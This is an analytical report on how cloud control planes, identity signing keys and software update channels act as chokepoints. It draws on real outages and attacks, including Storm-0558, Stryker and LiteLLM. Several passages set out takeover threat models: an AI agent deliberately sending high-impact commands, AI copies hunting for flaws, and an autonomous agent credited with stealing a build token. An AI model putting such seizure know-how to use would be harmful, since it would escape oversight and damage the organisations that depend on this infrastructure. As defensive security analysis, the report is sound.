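Computing power is also concentrated at individual sites. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents on one Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, over 40% of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole company. SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites held nearly 90% of its computing power.

In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck several Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon said that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that water used to fight fires caused further damage in some cases. Haranas reports that cloud services failed in both countries but not worldwide. Some weeks later, drone activity disrupted Amazon's data centers in the region again, and customers had to move their workloads to Amazon data centers elsewhere.

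Technical faults, as well as war, can cause this kind of disruption. In October 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's three London data center zones. Google also blamed a misconfigured power controller. The failure disrupted services for about six hours and affected businesses including Royal Mail, HSBC and Lloyds Bank.

Distance is a good defense against drones and broken cables. Amazon's customers in the Gulf could move to its working data centers elsewhere, which a small local host might not have had. In this respect a giant provider can be safer than many small ones. But Amazon's control planes still managed the customers' new servers. An intruder who had seized those control planes might have been able to reach the new servers too, depending on how well Amazon separates one region's controls from another's.

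## Cloud control planes and orchestration systems

A control plane usually keeps a record of how everything should be set up, and software on or near each machine continually adjusts the machine to match. Anyone who can edit the record can therefore change every machine configured from it.

### From one change to thousands of machines

The details differ between providers, but a change usually goes through five steps.

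1. A person or program sends the control plane a request with an access token. The control plane checks that the token is valid and that its holder may make the change.
2. The control plane writes the change into a central database.
3. The database copies the change to other data centers, sometimes within seconds.
4. Software near each machine reads the new entry and carries it out, for example by starting a program or closing a network route.
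5. Monitoring software tests whether the machines still work. It may respond automatically, for instance by sending traffic away from a machine that has stopped answering.

Only the first step checks who requested the change. After that, the machines act on the entry because it is in the database, much as the infusion pumps load any file with a valid signature.

Cloudflare advertises customers' own blocks of internet addresses, meaning that it tells other networks to send traffic for those addresses to Cloudflare. According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), withdrawing a block works roughly as follows. The customer sends a request to a central service, which instructs Cloudflare's machines to stop advertising the block. Once enough machines have received the instruction, the routers announce the withdrawal to the rest of the internet.

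DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services need, has hundreds of thousands of address records that direct requests to working machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two programs manage these records. The Planner writes plans for them, and three copies of the Enactor put the plans into effect from separate groups of data centers. Having three copies protects against a fire or power cut in one place, but not against a bad plan, because all three apply whatever the Planner has written.

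### What orchestration software can order

Orchestration software decides which programs run on which machines. The best-known example is Kubernetes, free software that began at Google. The pump manufacturer might use it for its update service. An engineer writes that 200 copies of version 5 should be running, and Kubernetes finds machines with room for them, starts the copies and replaces any that die. If she changes the 5 to a 6, Kubernetes replaces all 200 with version 6. An administrator can also have Kubernetes run a program on every machine it manages, hand out the passwords that programs need, and change which programs can communicate.

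This constant correction is useful in an accident, but it would also help an intruder. If a technician stops a hostile program on one machine, Kubernetes starts it again, because the record still lists it. The defenders have to remove the program from the record, which they can't do if they have lost access to it.

A deployment pipeline takes a programmer's edit and automatically builds the new version of the software, tests it and installs it on the company's servers, using the pipeline's own credentials. Many companies also describe their servers and databases in text files that the pipeline applies, so a single edit to a file can create or delete a server or database. Device-management consoles give administrators similar control over employees' laptops and phones. With Microsoft's Intune, for example, an administrator can remotely install apps, change security settings or erase a lost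 laptop.

These systems differ in both the actions they allow and the number of machines they reach. Someone who seized Cloudflare's address system could cut customers off the internet but could not use it to run programs on their servers. Kubernetes can run almost any program, but usually only on one organization's machines.

### Bad data in every region

On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud failed around the world because of a fault in Service Control, which checks customers' requests against quotas and policies. Google had added new checks on May 29 and released the code one region at a time so that any fault would show up before it spread. But the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), such a change came at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, when a policy with blank fields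 was entered into a database that copied it worldwide within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blanks, so it crashed and restarted repeatedly in every region.

Google had rolled out the code in stages, but not the policy data. According to the copy of its report on Ventrata's status page, the code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, a switch that would have let engineers turn on the checks gradually. The code did have a "red button" for turning them off. Most regions recovered within two hours, but in one large region the restarting programs overloaded the database by all accessing it at once. BestHub attributes this to the lack of a random delay between restarts. The outage affected more than 50 services, but according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, it did not directly affect the infrastructure customers already had running.

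A file did similar damage at Cloudflare on November 18, 2025. The file lists the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor to a website is a bot. Because bots change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes and rapidly sends it to its whole network. That morning, according to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that builds the file began to return duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the limit in the software that handles customers' traffic, and the software crashed.

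Cloudflare's engineers had updated only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. They suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. They eventually fixed the network by putting an older file into the same distribution queue that had carried the bad one. The software had trusted the bad file because it came from inside Cloudflare, and the company now plans to check such files as strictly as files from customers.

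An older version of Cloudflare's software, which some customers still used, did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away people. This is better evidence about seizure than the crashes are, because the machines accepted a bad file and kept working, but made different decisions about who could access thousands of websites. An intruder who controlled the file might have been able to do the same on purpose.

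### An empty address and a cleanup job

Amazon's outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, began when one Enactor fell behind and overwrote a new plan with a much older one. Another Enactor then deleted the older plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB's main address record for the Northern Virginia region empty. Programs that needed DynamoDB could no longer find it, and engineers had to repair the record by hand because the automation could not.

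They restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but by then the outage had affected the system that manages virtual servers. That system needs DynamoDB to renew its "leases" on physical machines, and many of the leases had expired. When DynamoDB returned, there were so many to renew that they expired again before the work was done. AWS had no established procedure for this. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones until the next afternoon.

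The damage also crossed regional borders. Some customers elsewhere could not sign in to Amazon's management console, and users of its Redshift data service in every region lost one way of logging in because the software called an identity service in Virginia. Only one record had gone wrong, and most of the other systems failed because they depended on it. The outage is therefore better evidence of dependence than of central control. The repair is better evidence of how far that control reaches, since AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide while it fixed them.

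The Cloudflare cleanup job of February 2026 is closer to a hostile command, because the machines carried out its instructions exactly. The change was part of "Code Orange: Fail Small", a program Cloudflare had started to prevent large outages. Programmers had added the faulty code on February 5, and tests missed it because they covered customer requests but not a job that ran on its own. The job started at 17:56 UTC on February 20 and worked down the list until an engineer stopped it at 18:46.

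The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks in those 50 minutes, or 22 a minute. At that rate, withdrawing all 4,306 would have taken about three and a quarter hours, so the slow pace limited the damage as much as any safeguard did. Customers could restore many of the blocks themselves through Cloudflare's dashboard. But for about 300 blocks, the job had also deleted settings from Cloudflare's machines, and engineers had to send a new configuration to the whole network. Tuber and Trumic put the outage at six hours and seven minutes, though the start and end times in their timeline are five hours and seven minutes apart.

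A smaller mistake at the same company a month earlier shows how much a change's effect depends on where it applies. Cloudflare's *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* describes a faulty routing policy for a single location, Miami, that sent unwanted announcements from there to neighboring networks.

### Microsoft's overloaded gateways

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 12, 2026, lasted nearly 24 hours and affected users in 74 countries and territories (Kerravala, 2026, *Six days, six outages*). *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the number of people without email at 450 million. The cause was an update to the gateway servers that carry traffic to Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had rolled it out over several weeks in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, however, the update could make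 a server's processes block one another until the server stopped responding. Load tests missed this because they used older machines with fewer processor cores, which are less prone to the problem.

Microsoft's final incident report (2026) lists three conditions that coincided that day: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that almost 14% of the gateway capacity was unavailable. That alone would have given each remaining server about 16% more work. When a server failed, its traffic moved to the others, which then failed too. In under two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. Spreading the same traffic over the last fifth would have given each server five times its normal load.

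Boundaries between regions should have contained the Microsoft 365 outage, but a separate fault prevented them from working. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not fix the problem quickly because the change was months old. Waiting traffic also overloaded the servers as soon as they restarted. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the software's earlier behavior.

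The outage is weak evidence about how far a command can travel, because no command spread from server to server that day. The July update is better evidence, because it reached gateways around the world and a careful rollout did not reveal its flaw. Staged rollouts catch faults that appear quickly, so an attacker might get past them by planting a flaw that stays dormant until a signal or a busy day.

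There may soon be less time for those checks. Deutscher reports that AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, and that the US intelligence director, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks and blamed the week's outages on companies patching at a much larger scale. That explanation fits Microsoft's outage poorly, since Microsoft released its update slowly and months earlier. But companies are under real pressure to patch faster, and a company that installs a fix everywhere in a day has less chance to notice that the fix is faulty.

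### Locked out of the controls

Outages often disable the tools people need to respond to them. During the Amazon outage, some customers couldn't sign in or open a support case. During the Cloudflare outage in November 2025, most customers couldn't log in to the dashboard because the login page used one of Cloudflare's own failed services. The Microsoft outage took down Intune and Defender, its security software.

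Laravel (2026), which hosts other people's web applications, describes the February outage as a customer. Its servers and databases were working, but nobody could reach them. Cloudflare advised customers to restore their addresses through the dashboard, but Laravel's were locked as "withdrawn" and only Cloudflare could unlock them. A customer trying to leave a seized provider could face the same problem, except that an intruder would control the lock.

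### What an outage cannot show

In all five outages, the people and programs that made the changes already had permission to do so. The outages show how widely a bad command can spread, but not how hard it would be for an intruder to gain that permission.

Crashing a machine is also much easier than directing it. Google's software crashed because it could not process a blank field. To direct the machine, an intruder would need a message that the software accepts and that does something useful for the intruder. The quota system can refuse a customer's requests, for example, but nothing in Google's outage suggests that it can run new code on the customer's servers.

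Outages also don't show that an intruder could keep sending commands. At Cloudflare, an engineer was able to stop the cleanup job, and nobody restarted it. An intruder might have restarted it or locked the engineer out. But the company would have responded to an intruder by cancelling tokens and closing accounts, which it had no reason to do for a bug.

Accidents can also understate the danger, because an attacker can choose the worst hour and try to avoid alarms. On July 23, 2026, a maintenance program removed critical network routes in Microsoft's West US region. According to Messageware's *Microsoft 365 down a maintenance bug not an attack*, a safety check failed because a bug had corrupted the information it was checking. An intruder who could falsify that information might defeat such a check deliberately.

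Commands typed by people are somewhat better evidence. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes how an authorized employee trying to remove a few servers from a storage service in 2017 mistyped the command and removed many more. TechRadar's *This is what caused the recent huge Microsoft 365 and Teams outage* reports that a single command to one Microsoft router made every router in the company's wide-area network recalculate its routes, and they could not forward traffic properly in the meantime. Microsoft responded by blocking high-impact commands. Until then, an intruder or an AI agent with the same access as the employee who sent the command could presumably have sent it on purpose. AI agents have already damaged cloud systems by mistake.

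### The attack on Stryker

On March 11, 2026, attackers erased tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment, apparently through the company's own device management console, Microsoft Intune. Stryker quickly confirmed a cyberattack on its internal Microsoft systems, but not the method. VPN Central's *Stryker confirms destructive cyberattack as Handala-linked incident disrupts global operations* cautioned that the use of Intune was still unconfirmed, and SOCRadar called the full sequence an inference. Paubox has since reported that the investigation confirmed that the attackers took over an administrator's account, created a more powerful one and used Intune's ordinary wipe command on about 80,000 devices. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on the company's later regulatory filing, also describes an attack that abused Intune. This account is probably right, though the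 details come from press reports rather than a published post-mortem.

Handala, a pro-Iranian group, claimed responsibility and said it had wiped more than 200,000 devices in 79 countries and stolen 50 terabytes of data. The investigators found no sign that any data had left the company, and 80,000 is the better-supported number of devices. According to Paubox, the attackers used a malicious file to hide their activity, although some early reports said they used no malware. The wiping itself needed only a command that Stryker's devices were set up to carry out.

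A source quoted by BleepingComputer, and repeated by SOCRadar, said the wiping took place between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC. Stryker lost 80,000 devices, or about 440 a minute. At a steady pace, it would have lost about 22,000 if someone had stopped the wiping after 50 minutes, as the Cloudflare engineer did with the cleanup job.

The attack disrupted manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and Stryker sent many employees home. Britain's National Health Service set up an interim system for some orders. Stryker's medical devices kept working, according to ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026). The company had fully restored its operations by April 10 (Whooley, *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack*, 2026).

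The table compares the attack with the five outages. The times come from the providers' own accounts where possible. Google's times come from BTW Media, and Microsoft's come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

| Event | Reach | Mostly repaired after | Fully repaired after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | More than 50 services, worldwide | 2 hours in most regions | 7 hours 27 minutes |
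| Amazon, October 2025 | One region, with some login failures elsewhere | 2 hours 52 minutes for DynamoDB | 14 hours 32 minutes for most services |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Most of its core traffic | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | A quarter of customers' own address blocks | 2 hours 24 minutes | 5 hours 7 minutes |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | 74 countries and territories | 23 hours 50 minutes | About 36 hours |
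| Stryker, March 2026 | About 80,000 devices at one company | Not reported | Up to 30 days |

The Microsoft outage cut off more than 5,000 people for every device that Stryker lost. Their email came back when the servers recovered, but somebody had to set up each wiped device again. Destruction takes much longer to repair than an interruption, even when it affects far fewer machines.

The attackers had seized Stryker's Intune tenant rather than Microsoft's control plane, so they could send commands only to Stryker's devices. To repeat the attack on a hundred companies, they would have needed an administrator's account at each one or access to the system that serves them all. The November outage shows that Intune can stop working for many customers at once, but it isn't evidence that a single command could erase all their devices.

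Wiping the devices also ended the attackers' control over them. An erased laptop can't receive further commands until someone sets it up again, and a company is unlikely to overlook 80,000 erased devices. An intruder who wanted lasting control would have found Intune's ability to install software more useful, and would have tried to keep the laptops working.

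## Identity systems and signing keys

Someone who can forge logins may be able to enter thousands of companies as any of their employees without needing an account, whereas the attackers who wiped Stryker's devices needed an administrator's account at the company.

### How single sign-on works

Single sign-on lets people log in once and then use many services. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST guide, describes the usual sequence. When the pump manufacturer's engineer opens her work email, the email service redirects her browser to the identity provider. After she logs in, her browser takes a signed token back to the email service, which checks it before letting her in. When she opens the company's file store an hour later, the identity provider can issue another token without asking her to log in again.

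The token identifies the identity provider that issued it, the user, and the service it is meant for (its audience). It also contains the time of issue, an expiry time and a unique number that helps services reject copies. The email service first verifies the signature, using a list of public keys that the identity provider publishes. It should then confirm that the key is authorized to sign tokens for this kind of account, that the token is meant for the email service, and that it hasn't expired. A service that skips one of these checks may admit people whose tokens have genuine signatures but who aren't authorized to have access.

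Many services are "stateless", meaning that they rely on what a token contains and never check with the identity provider that it issued the token. A "stateful" service looks up each login in a central record, where a forged login would have no entry. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that people usually consider stateful systems more secure, but that these systems can be slow at large scale and rarely work between separate organizations. The logins that connect many companies therefore tend to depend most heavily on the signature.

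### Why the key is worth more than an account

A thief with an engineer's password can reach only what she can reach, and her security key may block even that. Anyone who holds the signing key can forge tokens for the engineer, her boss or any administrator, at every organization whose services accept that key. The forger skips the login, so passwords and security keys offer no protection, and resetting every password in the company wouldn't help.

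Forged tokens are also hard to spot. The identity provider has no record of issuing them, while the email service records what looks like an ordinary login. Comparing the two services' logs could expose the forgery, but only if someone thinks to do it.

The number of people a thief can impersonate with a stolen signing key depends on how many customers share that key. Suppose an identity provider serves 10,000 companies with 500 employees each. A thief who steals a key used by only one company can impersonate 500 people, while a thief who steals a key shared by all of them can impersonate five million. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that cloud providers replace a shared key at least every 30 days and a single customer's key at least every three months.

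### Storm-0558 and the key from 2016

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

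Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But its staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped replacing them altogether after that process caused a major cloud outage in 2021. This reduced the risk of another outage but left customers exposed to a much worse kind of failure. Microsoft also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The key was about seven years old when Storm-0558 used it, or 80 to 90 times the limit that NIST's draft now recommends.

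A consumer key should not have opened work email. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place because customers wanted applications that worked with both. Each service then had to check which kind of key had signed a token. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the email developers wrongly assumed that a standard software library did this check. After the email system began using the combined list in 2022, a token signed with a consumer key could open business mailboxes.

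With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could enter essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. It broke into those of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department detected the intrusion, which Microsoft had not noticed. The department's security staff had written an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16. They could write the alert only because the department paid for a premium license that included the necessary log. Storm-0558 had been in the Commerce Department's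 mail since June 6, but that department had no such license and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on June 23.

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised people's devices. British investigators followed its early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices. Microsoft did not realize until June 26 that the tokens hadn't come from its identity system. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later tried to reproduce the attack but could not forge a token without the key.

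As of March 2024, neither Microsoft nor the Board knew how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key and that the group had used a quantum computer. In September 2023, it announced that a system crash had probably left the key in a diagnostic file, which staff then moved to a less protected network where the hackers had compromised an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realized that it had no evidence that the key had been in such a file, but did not correct the announcement for six months. It still thinks the key probably escaped through some operational error. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

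This gap makes it hard to say how much capability the theft required. If staff had carelessly left the key in a file, a patient intruder with one engineer's account might have been able to take it. Breaking into the signing system would have been much harder. Microsoft found no sign of such a break-in, which slightly favors the first explanation, but it had not kept the logs that might have settled the question.

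Storm-0558 could issue tokens that Microsoft's services accepted, which gave it control of part of a chokepoint, but it used this control for espionage. The key could also have given it access to other Microsoft applications and to other companies' applications that accepted the key's signature. Microsoft thinks the group held back to avoid detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how much access the key could have given.

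### A way into almost every customer's directory

Two years later, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to get similar power without stealing a key. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organizations, gives each customer a tenant with a directory of the customer's users and their permissions. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes two weaknesses that together would have let him act as an administrator in other customers' tenants.

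The first weakness was an undocumented type of token that Microsoft's services used among themselves. It let one service act as any user in a tenant, and it bypassed the customer's security policies. Microsoft kept no log when it issued these tokens, and nobody could cancel one during the 24 hours it was valid. With this weakness alone, Mollema could have acted only within his own tenant. But an old interface to the directories failed to check which tenant a token came from, so a token from his test tenant also worked in other tenants.

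Mollema could have used it to become a top-level administrator in any tenant, except probably those in Microsoft's national clouds, which have their own signing keys. Such an administrator can create accounts and grant permissions, and through them reach the organization's email, files and cloud servers. Reading the directory this way would have left no trace, and changes to it would usually have been logged as if a real administrator had made them. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered the information needed to compromise most tenants worldwide within minutes. He tested only the individual steps, in his own tenants, so nobody knows how well a mass attack would have worked.

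He reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. A Microsoft executive told The Stack (2025) that the company had found no evidence of abuse. Given what the logs covered, that finding is stronger evidence that nobody used the flaw to change a directory than that nobody used it to read one.

For attackers like Stryker's, the flaw could have supplied an administrator's account at nearly every organization that used Entra ID.

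### How much skill it took

Mollema found the flaw while preparing conference talks. He changed the tenant number in a token, expecting the system to refuse it. He needed only an ordinary test setup, with no insider or team of hackers. But he had been studying the affected interface for years, and he first had to work out an authentication protocol that was new to him. Most of the difficulty was in finding the flaw. He told The Stack that requesting the token would be "trivial" for an attacker who already knew the method.

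This doesn't mean that any expert who tried would have succeeded. The public hears about the researcher who finds such a flaw, but not about those who look for one and fail. Suppose that 200 specialists study Microsoft's identity system, and that each has an independent 1% chance per year of finding a flaw this serious. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(0.99)^{200}\approx 0.87,$$

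or 87%, although each specialist still has only a 1% chance. Mollema's discovery is good evidence that such flaws exist and that one person can find them. It says much less about the odds for any one attacker.

An AI system running many copies might have odds closer to those of the whole group if the copies don't all look in the same places. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that attackers use frontier AI models to find vulnerabilities and chain them together, as Mollema chained his two weaknesses. Microsoft also uses AI to find and fix flaws, so the odds could rise or fall.

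New flaws keep turning up in Microsoft's identity systems. ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes one, fixed by April, in which a role for managing AI agents could lead to control of the whole tenant. In August 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in Entra ID with the highest possible severity score. A Microsoft engineer had discovered it, but attackers had reportedly exploited it, according to Help Net Security's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (2026).

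### DigiNotar and the loss of an issuer

Web browsers depend on signatures in much the same way. When someone visits Gmail, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that it belongs to Google. The browser accepts the certificate if its issuer is on the browser's trusted list. In 2011, browsers' lists included DigiNotar, a Dutch company that also issued certificates for the Dutch government.

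*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of the break-in at DigiNotar. An intruder entered the company's outer network on June 17, 2011, issued the first false certificate on July 10, and eventually compromised all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware module, but whenever a key was active, anyone who controlled the right server could make the module sign a certificate without removing the key. Protecting a key from theft therefore may not stop an attacker from using it.

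DigiNotar detected the breach on July 19 and revoked the false certificates it knew about, but kept the incident secret. It missed a certificate for Google. To get into Gmail accounts with it, an attacker also had to divert users to an impostor site. In August, attackers did this to users at about 298,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. As with Storm-0558, an outsider raised the alarm. According to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), DigiNotar admitted the breach only after someone in Iran posted on a forum about a browser warning.

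The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because the logs were on the compromised servers and the intruder had tampered with them. False certificates might also have had the same serial numbers and dates as real ones. The only safe response was to stop trusting everything DigiNotar had issued. Microsoft, Mozilla and Google removed the company from their products' lists of trusted issuers, as SecurityWeek reported, so its honest customers had to find another issuer.

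The internet could manage without DigiNotar, but Microsoft has more than a billion customers. If Microsoft's records had been as unreliable in 2023 as DigiNotar's were, rejecting every login it vouched for would have caused an enormous outage. The largest identity providers may be too important to distrust, even when distrusting them would be the safest response.

### What limits a forged login

A forged token works only at services that trust its issuer, and it gives the forger only the permissions of the person it names. Some older systems can't process tokens and use their own logins. The infusion pumps don't accept employees' logins, so someone posing as the engineer would still have to get the manufacturer to sign a hostile update.

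Other cloud providers had tighter limits than Microsoft in 2023. The Board found that Google recorded many of its tokens in a database when it issued them, which let it reject forgeries. Amazon had separate keys for each customer's users, and each signed request could authorize only one specific action. Oracle gave every customer its own pair of keys. Microsoft has since moved its signing keys into protected hardware (Microsoft, *Securing our future*, 2025) and split many types of key so that each has a narrower reach.

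Revoking a stolen key can quickly make it useless, once the owner knows which key to revoke. The identity provider removes the matching public key from its published list, and services then reject everything the stolen key has signed. Microsoft also had to clear stored copies of the old data in other systems. The Board dates the revocation to June 24, two days before Microsoft worked out that Storm-0558 was using the key, so one of the dates may be wrong. The group went back to phishing almost immediately, which suggests that it had no other key to the same mailboxes. Its failed attempts to use the revoked key also helped Microsoft trace what it had done, because nobody else had any reason to use that key.

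A single token can be harder to cancel, because a stateless service doesn't ask the identity provider whether the token is still valid. Galluzzo and Regenscheid therefore recommend that tokens generally expire within an hour. Someone who steals a one-hour token at a random moment can use it for 30 minutes on average, compared with 12 hours for a token that lasts a day.

Revoking a key or token doesn't undo what an intruder has already done with it. If the intruder used a forged administrator token to create a new account, that account has its own password and will keep working until someone finds and disables it.

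## Software updates and package registries

An intruder who wants to change the software on an infusion pump has to go through the manufacturer's update channel. Hackers have taken over many update channels, often without stealing a signing key. They can add hostile code before the vendor signs the update, so that the vendor's signature covers it.

### Five steps to an update

Most updates go through five steps.

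1. Source: programmers edit the code in a shared store, such as the website GitHub.
2. Build: a server turns the code into an installable package, usually adding components that other people wrote.
3. Signature: the vendor signs the package, often automatically.
4. Distribution: the vendor puts the package on a server that customers' machines check for updates.
5. Installation: each machine verifies the signature and installs the package, often with full administrative rights.

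The signature shows that nobody has altered the package since the third step. It offers no protection against changes in the first two.

In 2017, Russian military hackers broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, a tax program with about 400,000 customers in Ukraine, and hid a back door in several updates. The back door was inside one of M.E.Doc's own components, so the hackers probably had access to the source code or the build process. They also controlled the update server. On June 27 they used the back door to release NotPetya, which scrambled data beyond recovery and spread by itself through company networks. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The US government put the total damage at $10 billion.

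Russian intelligence officers compromised Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds, by replacing a file while the build server was assembling the program. The source therefore looked clean, and the finished update had a genuine signature. Starting in March 2020, up to 18,000 customers received the update. The hackers then broke into about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies, and the operation stayed secret until December 2020.

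The XZ back door of 2024 began at the source step. XZ is a free compression tool in most versions of Linux, and one volunteer had maintained it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to it, gained the right to publish releases, and hid a back door in two of them. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test machine were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ about five weeks after the first bad release, when the back door had reached mainly test versions of Linux. Only the holder of a secret key could have used the back door, so if it had spread, one group could have commanded an enormous number of servers.

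### How one program pulls in hundreds of others

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They download ready-made packages from a registry, a public collection where almost anyone can publish. PyPI, the registry for the programming language Python, gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

Each package lists the other packages it needs, and the installer fetches those too. If a program needs 10 packages, each of which needs 5 more, each of which needs 3 more, installing the program brings in 210 packages. The programmer may recognize only the first 10, but the publisher of any of the 210 can change what the program's users run.

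A programmer can "pin" a package by telling the installer to accept only one specific version. Otherwise, the installer usually takes the newest version available. Many companies have build servers that reinstall everything several times a day, so a new release can reach thousands of machines within minutes without anyone deciding to update.

Anyone who can publish a popular package can send updates to every user who hasn't pinned its version. The registry is a much bigger chokepoint because it serves every package. In the attacks on Python packages described below, the hackers gained only the right to publish particular packages.

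### The poisoned scanner

LiteLLM is a free Python package that passes a program's requests to many AI providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports more than 95 million downloads a month. Companies often run it as a shared gateway that holds their API keys for every provider they use.

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security. Programmers run Trivy on their build servers to look for known vulnerabilities, and it needs to read nearly everything there, including passwords and keys. In late February, someone exploited a misconfiguration to steal a token from Trivy's build system. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw, while Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a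 Backdoor* gives only a username. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attacker kept some access.

On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish a hostile version of Trivy. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy add-on to hostile code, so programmers who had pinned the add-on by its label received the hostile code. The scanner still produced normal results. For Trivy's users, the attack entered at the source step, and Trivy's own release system then built the hostile version.

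LiteLLM's build server automatically installed the newest version of Trivy. According to Trend Micro, that version of the scanner, which was malicious, copied the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. On March 24, TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attackers bypassed its release system, so they changed the packages on PyPI but not the source code. Neither version matched any release in LiteLLM's public code, but installers don't normally check for that.

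The hostile code in the first version ran only on machines that used LiteLLM as a gateway. In the second, it ran whenever any Python program started. It collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

A mistake exposed the attack, because the second version kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. At FutureSearch, an AI research company, a plugin in an engineer's code editor downloaded this version six minutes after its release, and the laptop froze. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the plugin had installed LiteLLM without the engineer choosing it. The engineer found the cause with help from the AI tool Claude Code, and FutureSearch reported it to PyPI. Trend Micro thinks the malware could otherwise have run for days or weeks.

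PyPI blocked the two versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. By then, people and build servers had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so the many accounts in which the versions were available for only 40 or 46 minutes are probably wrong.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a hostile version. LiteLLM's own gateway image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe because it pinned its packages.

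### What the attackers took

In August 2026, several security companies obtained a collection of the stolen files. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) counts 433,909 files in a 153 GB archive and links some of them to 2,488 company domains. It attributes all of the files to LiteLLM, but the dates SOCRadar found contradict this. The first capture came on March 19, 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy appeared. Of the 2,188 organizations in SOCRadar's records, 95% appeared before March 24, so they probably lost their data through Trivy.

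Removing a bad package doesn't cancel the keys it has already copied. SOCRadar found Amazon cloud keys from 321 organizations and OpenAI keys from 157. CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the stolen credentials were live when the malware captured them. In tests reported by TechRadar, the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some still worked nearly five months later, even though the organization concerned said it had replaced them.

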